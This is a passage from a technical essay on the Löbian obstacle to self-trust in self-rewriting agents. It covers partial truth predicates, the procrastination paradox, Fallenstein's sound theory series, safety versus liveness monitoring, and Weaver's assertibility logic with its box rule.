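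Weaver adds that delegating actions is harder than delegating proofs. When an assistant reports a theorem, the agent has to accept only that theorem. A successor that acts on its own might rely on any theorem it finds, so the agent has to approve all of them in advance. One way to avoid this is to let the successor think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

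### Why gaps do not help

Weaver rejects the idea of using a partial truth predicate to let an agent trust its later self, remarking that a predicate like Kripke's would be no improvement because Löb's theorem still applies. The idea is attractive because the agent seems to be missing a notion of truth. If it could say that everything S proves is true, it could infer A in all the cases in the table. A partial truth predicate applies to sentences of the language that contains it, so the agent might hope to say this about a successor that uses the same system.

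Löb's theorem still applies to PKF because provability has no gaps. "A is provable in PKF" is a claim of arithmetic, so it is true or false even if A itself has no truth value. *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth* (Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten, 2017) starts from a much weaker theory than PKF, and even that theory proves "B or not B" for every arithmetical sentence B. Classical reasoning is therefore available for everything that Löb's theorem needs.

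Suppose an agent uses PKF, A is an arithmetical claim about the agent's program, and PKF proves "if A is provable, then A".

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is provable, then A".
2. Suppose that C is provable. Then "if C is provable, then A" is provable too.
3. PKF can check proofs, so "C is provable" is itself provable.
4. From 2 and 3, A is provable. So, by the assumption about A, A holds.
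5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if C is provable, then A. This is equivalent to C, so PKF has now proved C.
6. So C is provable and, by step 5, A holds. PKF has proved A.

This is Curry's paradox with "provable" in place of "true". PKF blocks Curry's paradox at the counterpart of step 5, because deriving a conclusion from a supposition does not establish a conditional when the supposition lacks a truth value. Here the supposition, "C is provable", has a truth value, so step 5 is correct.

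Stating the trust in terms of truth does not remove the Löbian obstacle. If PKF proved "every theorem of PKF is true", it would also prove that if 0 = 1 is a theorem, then "0 = 1" is true, and hence 0 = 1, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gaps block paradoxes about truth, but this obstacle comes from arithmetic, so a partial truth predicate does not let an agent trust a successor that uses the same system.

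Whittle (2017) points out in *Proving Unprovability* that this result concerns provability as expressed in arithmetic through code numbers. Whittle instead adds a new predicate intended to mean "provable in this very theory" and treats it as Kripke or Gaifman treats "true". The theory can then prove its own consistency in terms of the new predicate.

An agent would gain little from proving its own consistency in the new sense, because it learns what its successor can prove by studying the successor's code, and facts about code are arithmetical. If the agent could show that everything provable in the arithmetical sense is also provable in the new sense, it could prove its own consistency in the arithmetical sense, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So the agent cannot apply its consistency proof to its successor's program.

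### Where the proof of soundness fails

The theory CT proves that Peano arithmetic is sound by proving that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own soundness this way, so some step of the argument must fail. In 2006, Field examined many theories of truth to find out which step fails.

In KF with the consistency axiom, the agent cannot show that the axioms are true. For example, "L or not L", where L is the liar sentence, is an axiom of classical logic, but KF proves that neither L nor "not L" is true, so the disjunction is not true either. In *What is Logical Validity?*, Field finds it odd to believe the liar sentence without believing that it is true, since truth is then no longer the proper object of belief.

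If KF instead has the axiom that at least one of A and "not A" is always true, it proves that L and "not L" are both true. The failure is then in a rule of inference, modus ponens. The sentence "not L, or 0 = 1" is true because "not L" is true, and this sentence is the conditional "if L, then 0 = 1". L and this conditional are both true, but modus ponens derives "0 = 1" from them, which is not true.

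Adding "every theorem of KF is true" as an axiom makes the problem worse. Fischer and colleagues note that arithmetic and the construction of L give the theorem "either L holds and L is not true, or L does not hold and L is true". If this theorem is true, KF's axioms for "and" and "or" imply that L and "not L" are both true. This is a contradiction if KF includes the consistency axiom; otherwise, the agent has to accept that L is a glut.

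An agent could follow Reinhardt and accept a sentence only if its successor proves that the sentence is true. Castaldo and Stern explain that the sentences KF proves true hold in every fixed point, but the agent cannot prove in KF that all of them hold. For an arithmetical sentence A, KF proves "A is true" exactly when it proves A, so the agent still faces the Löbian obstacle.

PKF's axioms pose no problem, and its rules preserve truth, but the agent fails when it tries to prove that the rules do so by induction on the length of proofs. Proofs in PKF contain inferences such as "from L, infer L". To cover this inference, the agent needs the conditional "if L is true, then L is true", which has no truth value in PKF's logic.

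Field's theory has a better conditional and proves "if L, then L", but Curry's sentence still causes a problem. Let K be equivalent to "if K is true, then 0 = 1". From K, the agent may infer "K is true" by capture, and then 0 = 1 by modus ponens. This reasoning is correct and shows why nobody should accept K. But the claim that the inference from K to 0 = 1 preserves truth is "if K is true, then '0 = 1' is true", which is equivalent to K. The agent can therefore use the inference but cannot assert that it preserves truth, because it would then have to accept K, and so 0 = 1.

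Field (2009), in *What is the Normative Role of Logic?*, connects logic to rational belief and concludes that a valid inference is not simply one that necessarily preserves truth. If some premises obviously entail a conclusion, an agent's degree of belief in the conclusion should be at least the sum of its degrees of belief in the premises, minus the number of premises, plus one. For two premises each believed to degree 0.95, the minimum is 0.9. An agent can therefore regard its successor's inferences as rational without claiming that they preserve truth. But this gives little reassurance about long arguments, since with twenty such premises the minimum is 0.

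Davey's *A Note on the Unprovability of Consistency in Formal Theories of Truth* describes classical theories in which none of these failures occurs. In each theory, if A is an axiom, so is "A is true", and this applies to the new axioms too. The theory also proves that modus ponens preserves truth and that "0 = 1" is not true. An agent using such a theory can prove individually that each axiom is true, and so that the conclusion of any particular proof is true, but it cannot prove that all its axioms are true. Davey attributes this to the theory having no finite axiomatization. The agent can check its successor's proofs one by one and never find a reason for distrust, but it can't approve them all in advance.

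### Successors with weaker systems

The argument for a rewrite works if the successor's system is weaker than the agent's. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a sequence of systems in which T0 is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each later system adds the soundness scheme for the one before it. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent has reached T0 and cannot justify another in this way.

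As with levels of truth, starting at an infinite level does not help. (There are also endless sequences in which each system trusts the next, but only for a restricted class of claims.)

The agent also loses some mathematical ability with each rewrite. Suppose T0 is Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC. For each number h, T0 proves that no program can count down forever through the ordinals below a tower of h ωs, but it cannot prove this for every h at once. T1 can, because it proves that T0 proves each case and assumes that whatever T0 proves is true. A parent using T1 might therefore approve a plan because it can prove that the plan will end, while its successor, using T0, could not prove this.

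### Accepting soundness as a new commitment

A designer who gives an agent the system T presumably believes T is sound. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its soundness, even though the theory does not prove it. An agent could then add the soundness scheme for T to its axioms.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) discusses a derivation of this thesis for arithmetical theories from two principles that look much weaker. The first applies when a fast procedure turns every proof in theory A into a proof of the same sentence in theory B, and a weak arithmetic can verify that it does. Accepting B then brings all the commitments of A. The second principle is that if a weak arithmetic proves that every numerical instance of a claim is an axiom of a theory, then accepting the theory commits one to the general claim.

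1. Take any property F and any particular numbers p and n. T proves "if p codes a proof of F(n), then F(n)". A calculation settles whether p codes such a proof. If it does, T proves F(n), and if it does not, T proves that it does not.
2. Adding all these sentences to T as axioms therefore gives no new theorems. By the first principle, the commitments stay the same.
3. Every instance is now an axiom. So, by the other principle, anyone who accepts T is committed to the general claim that, for all p and n, if p codes a proof of F(n), then F(n).

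The general claim is the soundness scheme for F. The argument relies mainly on the principle used in step 3, which lets us infer the general claim from all its instances. Reflectively coherent trust lacked this kind of step.

Critics of the thesis, including the philosopher Walter Dean, reply that a person's reasons for accepting a theory may not be reasons for accepting that it is sound. For example, adding the soundness scheme to Peano arithmetic allows a proof of transfinite induction up to ε0, which Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove. Someone might accept Peano arithmetic but have doubts about that much induction.

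Adding the soundness scheme can also do harm. Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but it proves that 0 = 1 is provable. An agent that used this theory and then added its soundness scheme would conclude that 0 = 1. So before an agent adds the scheme, its designer needs reason to think its present axioms are true as well as consistent.

A partial truth predicate is useful here. KF runs into trouble when the agent adds that all its theorems are true, but Fischer and colleagues show that theories in a partial logic do not. They begin with weak arithmetic and with capture and release as inferences. In this theory, the agent cannot even infer in general that "every n is F" is true when all its instances are. They add a rule that lets the agent rely on whatever it can show the theory supports, then apply it again to the enlarged theory.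 Two rounds yield all of PKF and more transfinite induction than PKF has, and further rounds reach the strength of KF.

But each round produces a new system, and the agent has reason to trust only the earlier ones. If it adds the soundness of T to T, it can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the enlarged system. This is the descending sequence again, except that the agent can now add another level whenever it is willing to accept another commitment.

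### Giving up some insight into one's own beliefs

Löb's theorem has a counterpart for belief, with "the agent believes that" in place of "it is provable that". According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), this counterpart follows when the language contains self-referential sentences, the agent believes every theorem of the logic, and its beliefs satisfy closure and positive introspection.

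Suppose we adopt the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Then the agent does not believe 0 = 1, so "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem. The agent believes every theorem, so it believes this conditional. By Löb's theorem for belief, it therefore believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom. Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief all fail in this way once they allow self-reference.

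Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics keep the principles that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent, but drop positive introspection. They also drop negative introspection for belief, which would bring positive introspection back. In one logic, an agent believes A only if it does not believe that it does not know A. In the other, weaker logic, an agent believes A only if it does not *know* that it does not know A.

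These logics avoid Löb's theorem, but self-referential sentences can still make them inconsistent. They still contain release for knowledge, and the agent still knows every theorem, which is enough to derive the knower paradox without positive introspection. Ahrenbach's counterexamples show only that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms when the language has no self-referential sentences.

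A smaller logic with only belief, closure and consistency can allow a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe this sentence". But the agent may then believe the sentence while believing that it does not believe it.

An agent that works by proof cannot make this trade. It has positive introspection because it can check proofs, and it needs that ability to verify its suggester's work.

### Proofs of limited length

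Real agents can search only for proofs up to some maximum length, but Löb's theorem remains an obstacle for them when that maximum is large. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem in 2016. Roughly, suppose that a system proves, for every limit k, that a certain claim about k holds if the claim has a proof of at most k symbols. Then the system proves the claim for every sufficiently large k.

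The bounded theorem can also help agents rely on each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, a short enough proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by the bounded theorem they do, provided that k is large enough.

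## Can a duty be passed on for ever and still count as kept?

The Löbian obstacle makes an agent too cautious to hand over to a successor that reasons as well as it does. An agent that fully trusts its successor can make the opposite mistake, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2013 technical note, *The Procrastination Paradox*.

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some time, no matter when. In each state, it can press or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice in the next state. It presses by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good.

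1. Suppose the agent does not press now.
2. The next state will either press, or wait because it has proved that a later state will press.
3. If the next state has proved this, it is true. (The agent trusts its successor's proofs.)
4. Either way, some later state will press.
5. So waiting is as good as pressing, and the agent may wait.

In the next state, the agent faces the same situation, reasons in the same way and also waits. It therefore never presses the button, although in every state it has a proof that it will. Refusal by default does not help, because under that rule the agent still accepts any plan it has proved to comply.

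The mistake is in step 3. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot take this step, so it presses by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### An endless series of theories

If all the states use the same system, step 3 makes that system inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. This could explain the agent's failure, since an inconsistent system can justify anything. But Yudkowsky's note presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that consistent theories can fail too.

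Suppose state 0 uses a theory U₀, state 1 uses U₁, and so on without end. Suppose also that each theory contains Peano arithmetic and proves the soundness scheme for the next one, and that a single program can list all their axioms. According to the theorem, these theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

The button story provides a proof. Suppose each state has a generous time limit to search for a proof in its own theory that some later state presses the button. It waits if it finds one and presses the button otherwise. This rule is circular, but the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate.

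1. By the rule, Uₙ proves that either state n+1 presses, or Uₙ₊₁ proves that some state after n+1 presses.
2. Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound, so in the second case some state after n+1 really does press.
3. Uₙ has therefore proved that some state after n presses.
4. This proof is short, so state n finds it and waits. The same holds for every n.
5. So no state ever presses, and every one of the theories has proved something false.

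Each theory is also omega-inconsistent. For any particular state, U₀ can prove by following the calculation that the state does not press, yet it also proves that some state presses. FS was omega-inconsistent in the same way about the plan to shut down at the first untrue verdict.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a consistent series of this kind. Its definition looks suspicious because each theory's axioms mention the next theory, whose axioms mention the one after that. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one series of theories fits such a definition.

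### How a false promise can be consistent

A nonstandard model of arithmetic satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" that come after 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers. Such models exist because first-order axioms cannot guarantee that the ordinary numbers are the only ones.

Trinity College Dublin's *Integers can be infinite* shows why the axioms cannot do this. We can add to Peano arithmetic a new name, a, and the axioms "a is not 0", "a is not 1", "a is not 2" and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and a could then be any ordinary number they don't rule out. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the enlarged theory is too. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees that the enlarged theory has a model, as *Nonstandard Arithmetic* (2020) explains, and in that model a must be a number other than 0, 1, 2 and so on.

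Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is also consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. According to *Nonstandard Models of Arithmetic 27* (2023), each model of the extended theory contains a "proof" of a contradiction, but not an ordinary proof. The code of this "proof" is an extra number.

In the same way, every model of U₀ contains a state that presses the button, but that state's number is larger than every ordinary number. The agent has promised to press in a state it will never reach. No calculation can show that the promise is false, because each one covers only finitely many states and the press could always come later.

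### Yablo's and Visser's paradoxes

In Yablo's paradox, each state's verdict is "no verdict of any later state is true". Ketland's *Yablo's Paradox and ω-inconsistency* (2005) shows that these verdicts are consistent under a natural formalisation, though omega-inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* explains that one can prove, for each ordinary number n, that verdict n is false. Concluding that all the verdicts are false requires the further assumption that there are no other numbers, which goes beyond ordinary arithmetic.

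Deriving an outright contradiction requires two general principles. The first is that, for every n, verdict n holds if and only if no later verdict is true. The second is that, for every n, verdict n is true if and only if it holds. Replacing either principle with an infinite list of its individual instances blocks the derivation.

Priest objects that the sequence is circular after all, because the formula behind all the verdicts refers to its own code. According to the encyclopedia, however, every formula of arithmetic with one blank is circular in this sense, so this circularity cannot explain why some are paradoxical and most are not. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox from the sequence, as it does from the liar. *Yablo’s Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (Leach-Krouse 2011) shows that the resulting sentences are undecidable and connects them to the consistency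 of the system.

Albert Visser published a related paradox in 1989 about levels of truth. An agent that starts at any level of Tarski's hierarchy eventually reaches the bottom. A hierarchy without a bottom seems to avoid this. In such a hierarchy, state n uses the predicate Trueₙ, which covers only sentences whose own truth predicates have larger numbers. No predicate applies to a sentence that contains it, and there is always another level for the next successor.

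But suppose the verdict of each state n is "no later verdict is trueₙ". Halbach and Rossi explain that the reasoning of Yablo's paradox still applies. They derive a contradiction, which is stronger than omega-inconsistency, because they treat the level as a variable and make claims about all levels at once. Yablo concluded in 2006 that keeping the levels apart is not enough to block paradox, and that the hierarchy must also have a bottom.

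Halbach and Rossi and the encyclopedia connect Yablo's paradox with Visser's, but they do not discuss postponed duties. The comparison with the button is still close, because endorsing a successor's theory as sound is much like calling its theorems true, and the series U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on has no last theory whose soundness rests on something else. The difference between a general principle and its instances matters here too. Each theory can consistently prove that the next is sound, but if Peano arithmetic could prove the general claim that every theory in the series proves the next one consistent, U₀ would be inconsistent. Fallenstein makes this point about a similar series in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*.

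### What sound theories can promise

Fallenstein's note describes joint work with Paul Christiano on a series of theories, V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on, that are all true of the natural numbers. Each Vₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one more axiom: "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, then for each n a calculation confirms that n does not code such a proof, so Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.

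The proof that these theories are themselves consistent has a surprising form.

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction in it. The extra axiom of Vₙ then adds nothing, so Vₙ amounts to Peano arithmetic. The theory before it amounts to Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and so on back to V₀. ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent.
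2. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then V₀ is consistent".
3. Now suppose V₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, V₀ is consistent. The later theories are consistent too, because if Vₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Vₙ would prove this as well as the opposite.

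Since each theory is consistent, all the extra axioms are true, which makes the theories sound.

Vₙ proves only that its successor is consistent, but this is enough for claims of the form "for every time t, a checkable condition holds". Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world, provided that a program can check whether the world still exists at time t. Suppose Vₙ₊₁ proves that the world exists at every time. If this were false, a calculation would show that the world is gone at some particular time. Vₙ₊₁ could prove the result of that calculation too, so it would be inconsistent. Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can accept its successor's conclusion.

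An agent can therefore keep handing over to successors for ever and still trust each one about such claims. Each successor can prove a little less, since Vₙ proves everything Vₙ₊₁ does and also that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. But the ordinals that measure the theories' strength cannot fall for ever, so from some point on they stay the same. An agent that starts at that point never runs out of strength, unlike one that descends from T7 to T0.

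The agent with the button cannot use this kind of trust, because "some later state presses" is a claim that something happens at some time, not that a condition holds at every time. A consistent theory might prove such a claim even if it is false. But if the agent uses these sound theories, it still keeps its duty. State 0 presses unless it finds a proof that a later state presses, in which case the proof is correct and a later state does press.

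### Safety, liveness and unfinished runs

Computer scientists call these two kinds of claim about an endless run of a program safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so one bad moment refutes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined it in 1985 as a property that every unfinished run can still go on to satisfy. "Every state is harmless" is a safety property, and "the agent presses the button in some state" is a liveness property that a single press confirms. Fallenstein's note does not use these terms, but its result covers safety properties that a program can check.

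The same distinction determines what an observer can learn while the agent is still running. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart designed a three-valued logic, LTL3, for monitoring programs. A monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Supervaluationists treat the sea battle similarly, by considering every possible future.

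| Standard | When the monitor reports "true" | When it reports "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Every state is harmless. | never | after the first harmful state |
| The agent presses in some state. | after the first press | never |
| The agent presses before state 100. | after the first press, if it comes in time | after state 99, if the agent has not pressed |
| The agent presses in infinitely many states. | never | never |

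The last standard is also a liveness property, but a monitor for it will always report "inconclusive", because it can't be confirmed by any number of presses or refuted by any amount of waiting.

"Inconclusive" is a verdict on an unfinished run, not a truth-value gap. If the agent never presses, "the agent presses in some state" is false of its whole run, although no monitor ever reports that it is false. "Kept(0)", by contrast, has no truth value in Kripke's least fixed point, even given the whole run.

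Monitoring and proof therefore complement each other for safety properties. The agent can prove in advance that its successors will be harmless, and a monitor will expose any mistake in the proof once it leads to harm. But a monitor never exposes a false promise to press eventually.

### Testing the remedies

One simple remedy is to let the agent wait only if waiting is strictly better than pressing. It then presses at once in the original story, because a later press is worth no more than an early one. But suppose the value of pressing rises with each delay, from 1/2 in state 0 to 3/4 in state 1, 7/8 in state 2 and so on. An agent that uses the unsound theories can then prove in every state that waiting is strictly better, and again it never presses.

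A deadline turns the duty into a safety property. Suppose the agent has to press the button before state 100, uses Fallenstein's sound theories, and waits whenever it finds a proof that a later state will press in time. State 99 could wait only if its theory proved a contradiction, so it presses. State 98 can prove that state 99's theory is consistent, so it knows that state 99 will press, and it waits. State 97 can prove that state 98 will either press or have a correct proof that state 99 will, so it waits too. Continuing this way, states 0 to 98 all wait and state 99 presses. The agent keeps its duty at the last possible moment, so a fault in state 99 alone could make it fail. A designer who wants the button pressed soon has to set an early deadline.

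**A well-founded order of successors** is more flexible. An order is well-founded if it contains no endless descending chain. The designer gives the agent a counter, requires every postponement to lower it, and makes the agent press when it reaches 0. If the counter starts at the ordinal ω, the first postponement must lower it to a whole number. The agent can choose this number once it knows more about the task, so the designer does not have to fix a deadline in advance. The designer can prove by induction along the countdown that the agent will press. This proof relies only on the rule for the counter, so the agent never has to trust its successors' proofs.

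Fallenstein's **parametric polymorphism** lets all the states use the same theory. The theory includes a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Under its weakened soundness scheme, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a claim about κ, then the claim holds of κ−1. If the agent knows that its successor has proved "the next κ steps are harmless", it can therefore infer that the successor's next κ−1 steps are harmless. If it also proves that its own next step is harmless, it has κ harmless steps, as its own standard requires.

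This theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the weakened scheme has no effect, and if the theory is sound for one number, it is also sound for the next. A proof about κ steps therefore holds for every number of steps, so the agent is harmless for ever. The transfinite version, which allows κ to be an infinite ordinal, can also handle a goal such as "press eventually, but choose the deadline later", which is again a countdown, but it cannot handle a duty without any countdown.

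**Discounting** gives later rewards less weight. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that gets a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, with weights that add up to a finite total. The claim that a plan is at least as good as the default then has an equivalent form:

For all times T and T′, the plan's reward up to T, plus all the weight that remains after T, is at least the default's reward up to T′.

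If a program can calculate the rewards and weights, this is a claim that a checkable condition holds for every pair of times. States that use the sound series can therefore trust one another's proofs of the claim.

For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent gets a reward of 1 in every state from the press onwards. If it waits in state 0, it can earn at most 1/2 in total. If it presses, it earns 3/4 by the end of state 1. This short calculation shows that waiting is worse, so the agent presses. Discounting also rules out the case in which each delay makes the press more valuable, because the value of a press has to approach the value of never pressing as the delay grows.

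But discounting changes what the agent cares about. With these weights, everything from state 20 onwards counts for less than a millionth of the total, so the agent would accept a permanent disaster starting then for a tiny gain today. Weights that fall more slowly only postpone this problem, since their total has to be finite.

### Is endless postponement unrealistic?

Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, argues that definitions of agents and their environments should avoid infinite sets. According to current physics, the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits, so an agent in it could not have infinitely many different successors. Hibbard proposes a consistent and complete theory for reasoning in a finite universe. The theory can be complete because a program could in principle settle any question by checking every case.

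The objection is right that we shouldn't expect a real machine to go through endless states. But a limit on information does not by itself limit waiting, since a program can repeat the same step without using more memory. A finite future also does not ensure that the agent acts in good time. The agent with 100 states waited 99 times, and one with 10¹⁰⁰ states could justify waiting in all but the last. The agent also cannot check every case in a universe much larger than itself, so it still needs general proofs about what its successors will do.

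An unsound theory can also cause trouble for an agent with a short life. The theories U₀, U₁ and so on can prove that a search will succeed when it never will. An agent that relies on such a proof might start the search and put off everything else until it has the answer. It would lose whatever it could have done in the meantime, even if someone switched it off the next day.

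## Can an agent rely on what is assertible instead of what is true?

An agent that works by proof gets stuck when it learns that a proof of A exists, because it cannot infer A from this. Weaver's solution does not allow this inference, but lets the agent act on the weaker conclusion that A is assertible. Weaver counts a sentence as assertible if there is a perfect rational justification, or warrant, for asserting it. In mathematics, a warrant is a proof in the informal sense of an argument that compels anyone who follows it to accept the conclusion.

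Assertibility goes beyond provability in any particular formal system. Anyone who knows that a system is sound can conclude, and so assert, that it is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem the system cannot prove this. Weaver (2015) argues in *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency* that any system proposed as a model of assertibility is therefore either too weak or not known to be sound, and so describes assertibility with axioms instead of defining it.

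### The axioms

For all sentences A and B, and every formula F(n):

- If A, then A is assertible. (Capture)
- "A and B" is assertible if and only if A is assertible and B is assertible.
- "A or B" is assertible if and only if A is assertible or B is assertible.
- "Every n is F" is assertible if and only if F(n) is assertible for every n.
- If F(n) is assertible for some n, then "some n is F" is assertible.
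- If "if A, then B" and A are both assertible, then B is assertible.

"Not A" is short for "if A, then 0 = 1".

Weaver accepts capture because a proof must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of A can see that A is provable. He refuses to make release, "if A is assertible, then A", an axiom, although it looks just as obvious. In *The semantic conception of proof* (2011), he argued that its justification is circular because someone who adopts release vouches for all proofs at once, including proofs that use release. This is like adding to a system an axiom that the system, including this axiom, is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that any such system is inconsistent.

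Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which lacks excluded middle, because it may be impossible to assign truth values to claims about what is assertible. This could happen if two supposed proofs each depended on the other's validity. Excluded middle still holds for purely arithmetical sentences.

A warrant need not be something an agent could write down. The axiom for "every" combines infinitely many warrants into one, and Weaver (2011) accepts this only if proofs may be infinitely long. Capture and excluded middle also imply that, for every arithmetical sentence A, either A or "not A" is assertible. No program can list all the truths of arithmetic, so an agent cannot always find out which one is assertible.

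### "This sentence is not assertible"

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Z that is equivalent to "Z is not assertible".

1. Suppose Z. Then Z is not assertible, by the construction of Z.
2. But by capture, Z is assertible. This contradicts step 1.
3. So not Z.
4. By capture, "not Z" is assertible.

The liar argument fails at its next step, which infers from "not Z" that Z is assertible. If that step were valid, Z would follow by release, contradicting "not Z". But "not Z" means "it is not the case that Z is not assertible", and in intuitionistic logic two negations do not cancel out. The agent can conclude only that if Z is assertible, then so is 0 = 1, because Z and "not Z" would both be assertible. *Constructive truth and circularity* (2009) contains similar results for "this sentence is not true", with truth understood as the existence of a proof.

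Adding either of the missing principles brings the trouble back:

- **Release:** if Z is assertible, then Z. Since not Z, it follows that Z is not assertible. But this is equivalent to Z, so the agent has proved both Z and "not Z".
- **Excluded middle:** either Z is assertible or it is not. If it is, then 0 = 1 is assertible. If it is not, then Z holds, which contradicts step 3, so everything follows. In both cases 0 = 1 is assertible.

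For an agent that acts on whatever is assertible, the result of adding excluded middle would be as bad as an outright contradiction, although it is not one.

### A system that shows its own theorems to be assertible

Weaver starts from a theory S that contains Peano arithmetic. The extended system, S□, adds the word "assertible", the axioms above and induction for sentences that contain the new word. It also has a "jump axiom", which states that all the other axioms are assertible. S□ proves that every theorem of S□ is assertible:

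1. Every axiom is assertible. The jump axiom covers the others, and capture covers the jump axiom itself.
2. Modus ponens, the only rule of inference, leads from assertible sentences to assertible ones. This follows from the axioms for "if" and "every".
3. So, by induction on the length of proofs, every theorem is assertible.

A theory cannot use this kind of argument to prove that its own theorems are true, but the argument works for assertibility because its conclusion is weaker. To derive the consistency of S□ from that conclusion, the agent would also need to know that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

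S□ proves that its own consistency is assertible. For every number g, S□ proves that it proves "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S□". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for "every", so is the general claim.

Weaver also proves that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S□ does not prove A, "A is assertible", "'A is assertible' is assertible" or any longer sentence of this kind. The proof reverses Kripke's construction by building a list of sentences to reject. At stage 0, the list contains all false arithmetical sentences, but no sentence of the form "B is assertible". Each later stage adds "B is assertible" if B was already on the list. A conditional joins the list if, at that stage or an earlier one, its second part is on the list and its first part is not.

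| Sentence | When it joins the list |
|---|---|
| 0 = 1 | stage 0 |
| Z | stage 0 |
| not Z | never |
| "0 = 1" is not assertible | stage 0 |
| "0 = 1" is assertible | stage 1 |

No axiom ever joins the list, and applying modus ponens to sentences off the list never yields one on it. So no theorem of S□ is on the list. In particular, S□ proves neither that 0 = 1 is assertible nor that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

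S has to be sound, not just consistent. For example, if S is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", then S□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

### A licence to act

Weaver adds a rule for action, the **box rule**: whenever A licenses an action, "A is assertible" licenses it too. Suppose the agent may hand over to state 1 once it has proved A, the claim that state 1 is harmless. The box rule then covers all the kinds of trust that blocked the proof-based agent:

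| What the agent knows | Why it may now act |
|---|---|
| An assistant has proved A in S□, or S□ has a proof of A that is too long to write out. | Every theorem of S□ is assertible, so A is. |
| For every n, S□ proves "state n is harmless". | Each of these claims is assertible, so "every state is harmless" is assertible. |
| Either A holds or S□ proves A. | A is assertible in the first case by capture, and in the second because it is a theorem. |

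Deleting "it is provable that" from a theorem can turn it into a false statement. The box rule avoids this because the agent can infer that a statement is assertible from its being provable, but not the reverse. The agent also cannot go from "if A is assertible, then B is assertible" to "'if A, then B' is assertible".

### What the agent gives up

The agent cannot infer A from "A is assertible" by a general implication. It can still reason about A's consequences, because if A implies B and A is assertible, then B is assertible too. But if it proves that A is assertible and later proves "not A", it can conclude only that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule then licenses anything that 0 = 1 would license. If S is sound, this cannot happen when A is an arithmetical claim.

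Weaver sometimes allows release as a rule of inference, so that an agent that has proved "A is assertible", rather than just supposed it, may infer A. The 2013 system omits this rule because using it weakens the result about theorems. For example, if the proof of A uses the rule once, the agent can infer only that "A is assertible" is assertible.

A stranger problem is that the agent can refute the claim that no falsehood is assertible. Suppose 0 = 1 is not assertible. Then Z is not assertible either, because if Z were assertible, 0 = 1 would be too. But "Z is not assertible" is equivalent to Z, which contradicts "not Z". So it is not the case that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

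In classical logic, this would mean that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver reads it intuitionistically and takes it to mean that we cannot rule out a conclusive proof of a falsehood. In *Truth and the liar paradox*, Weaver (2011) recommends leaving open a similar possibility about a liar sentence because doing so blocks the paradox, even though it would be disastrous if that possibility came true. An agent therefore cannot include "no falsehood is ever assertible" in its standard, since it can prove that this leads to a contradiction.

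### Adding truth and meaningfulness

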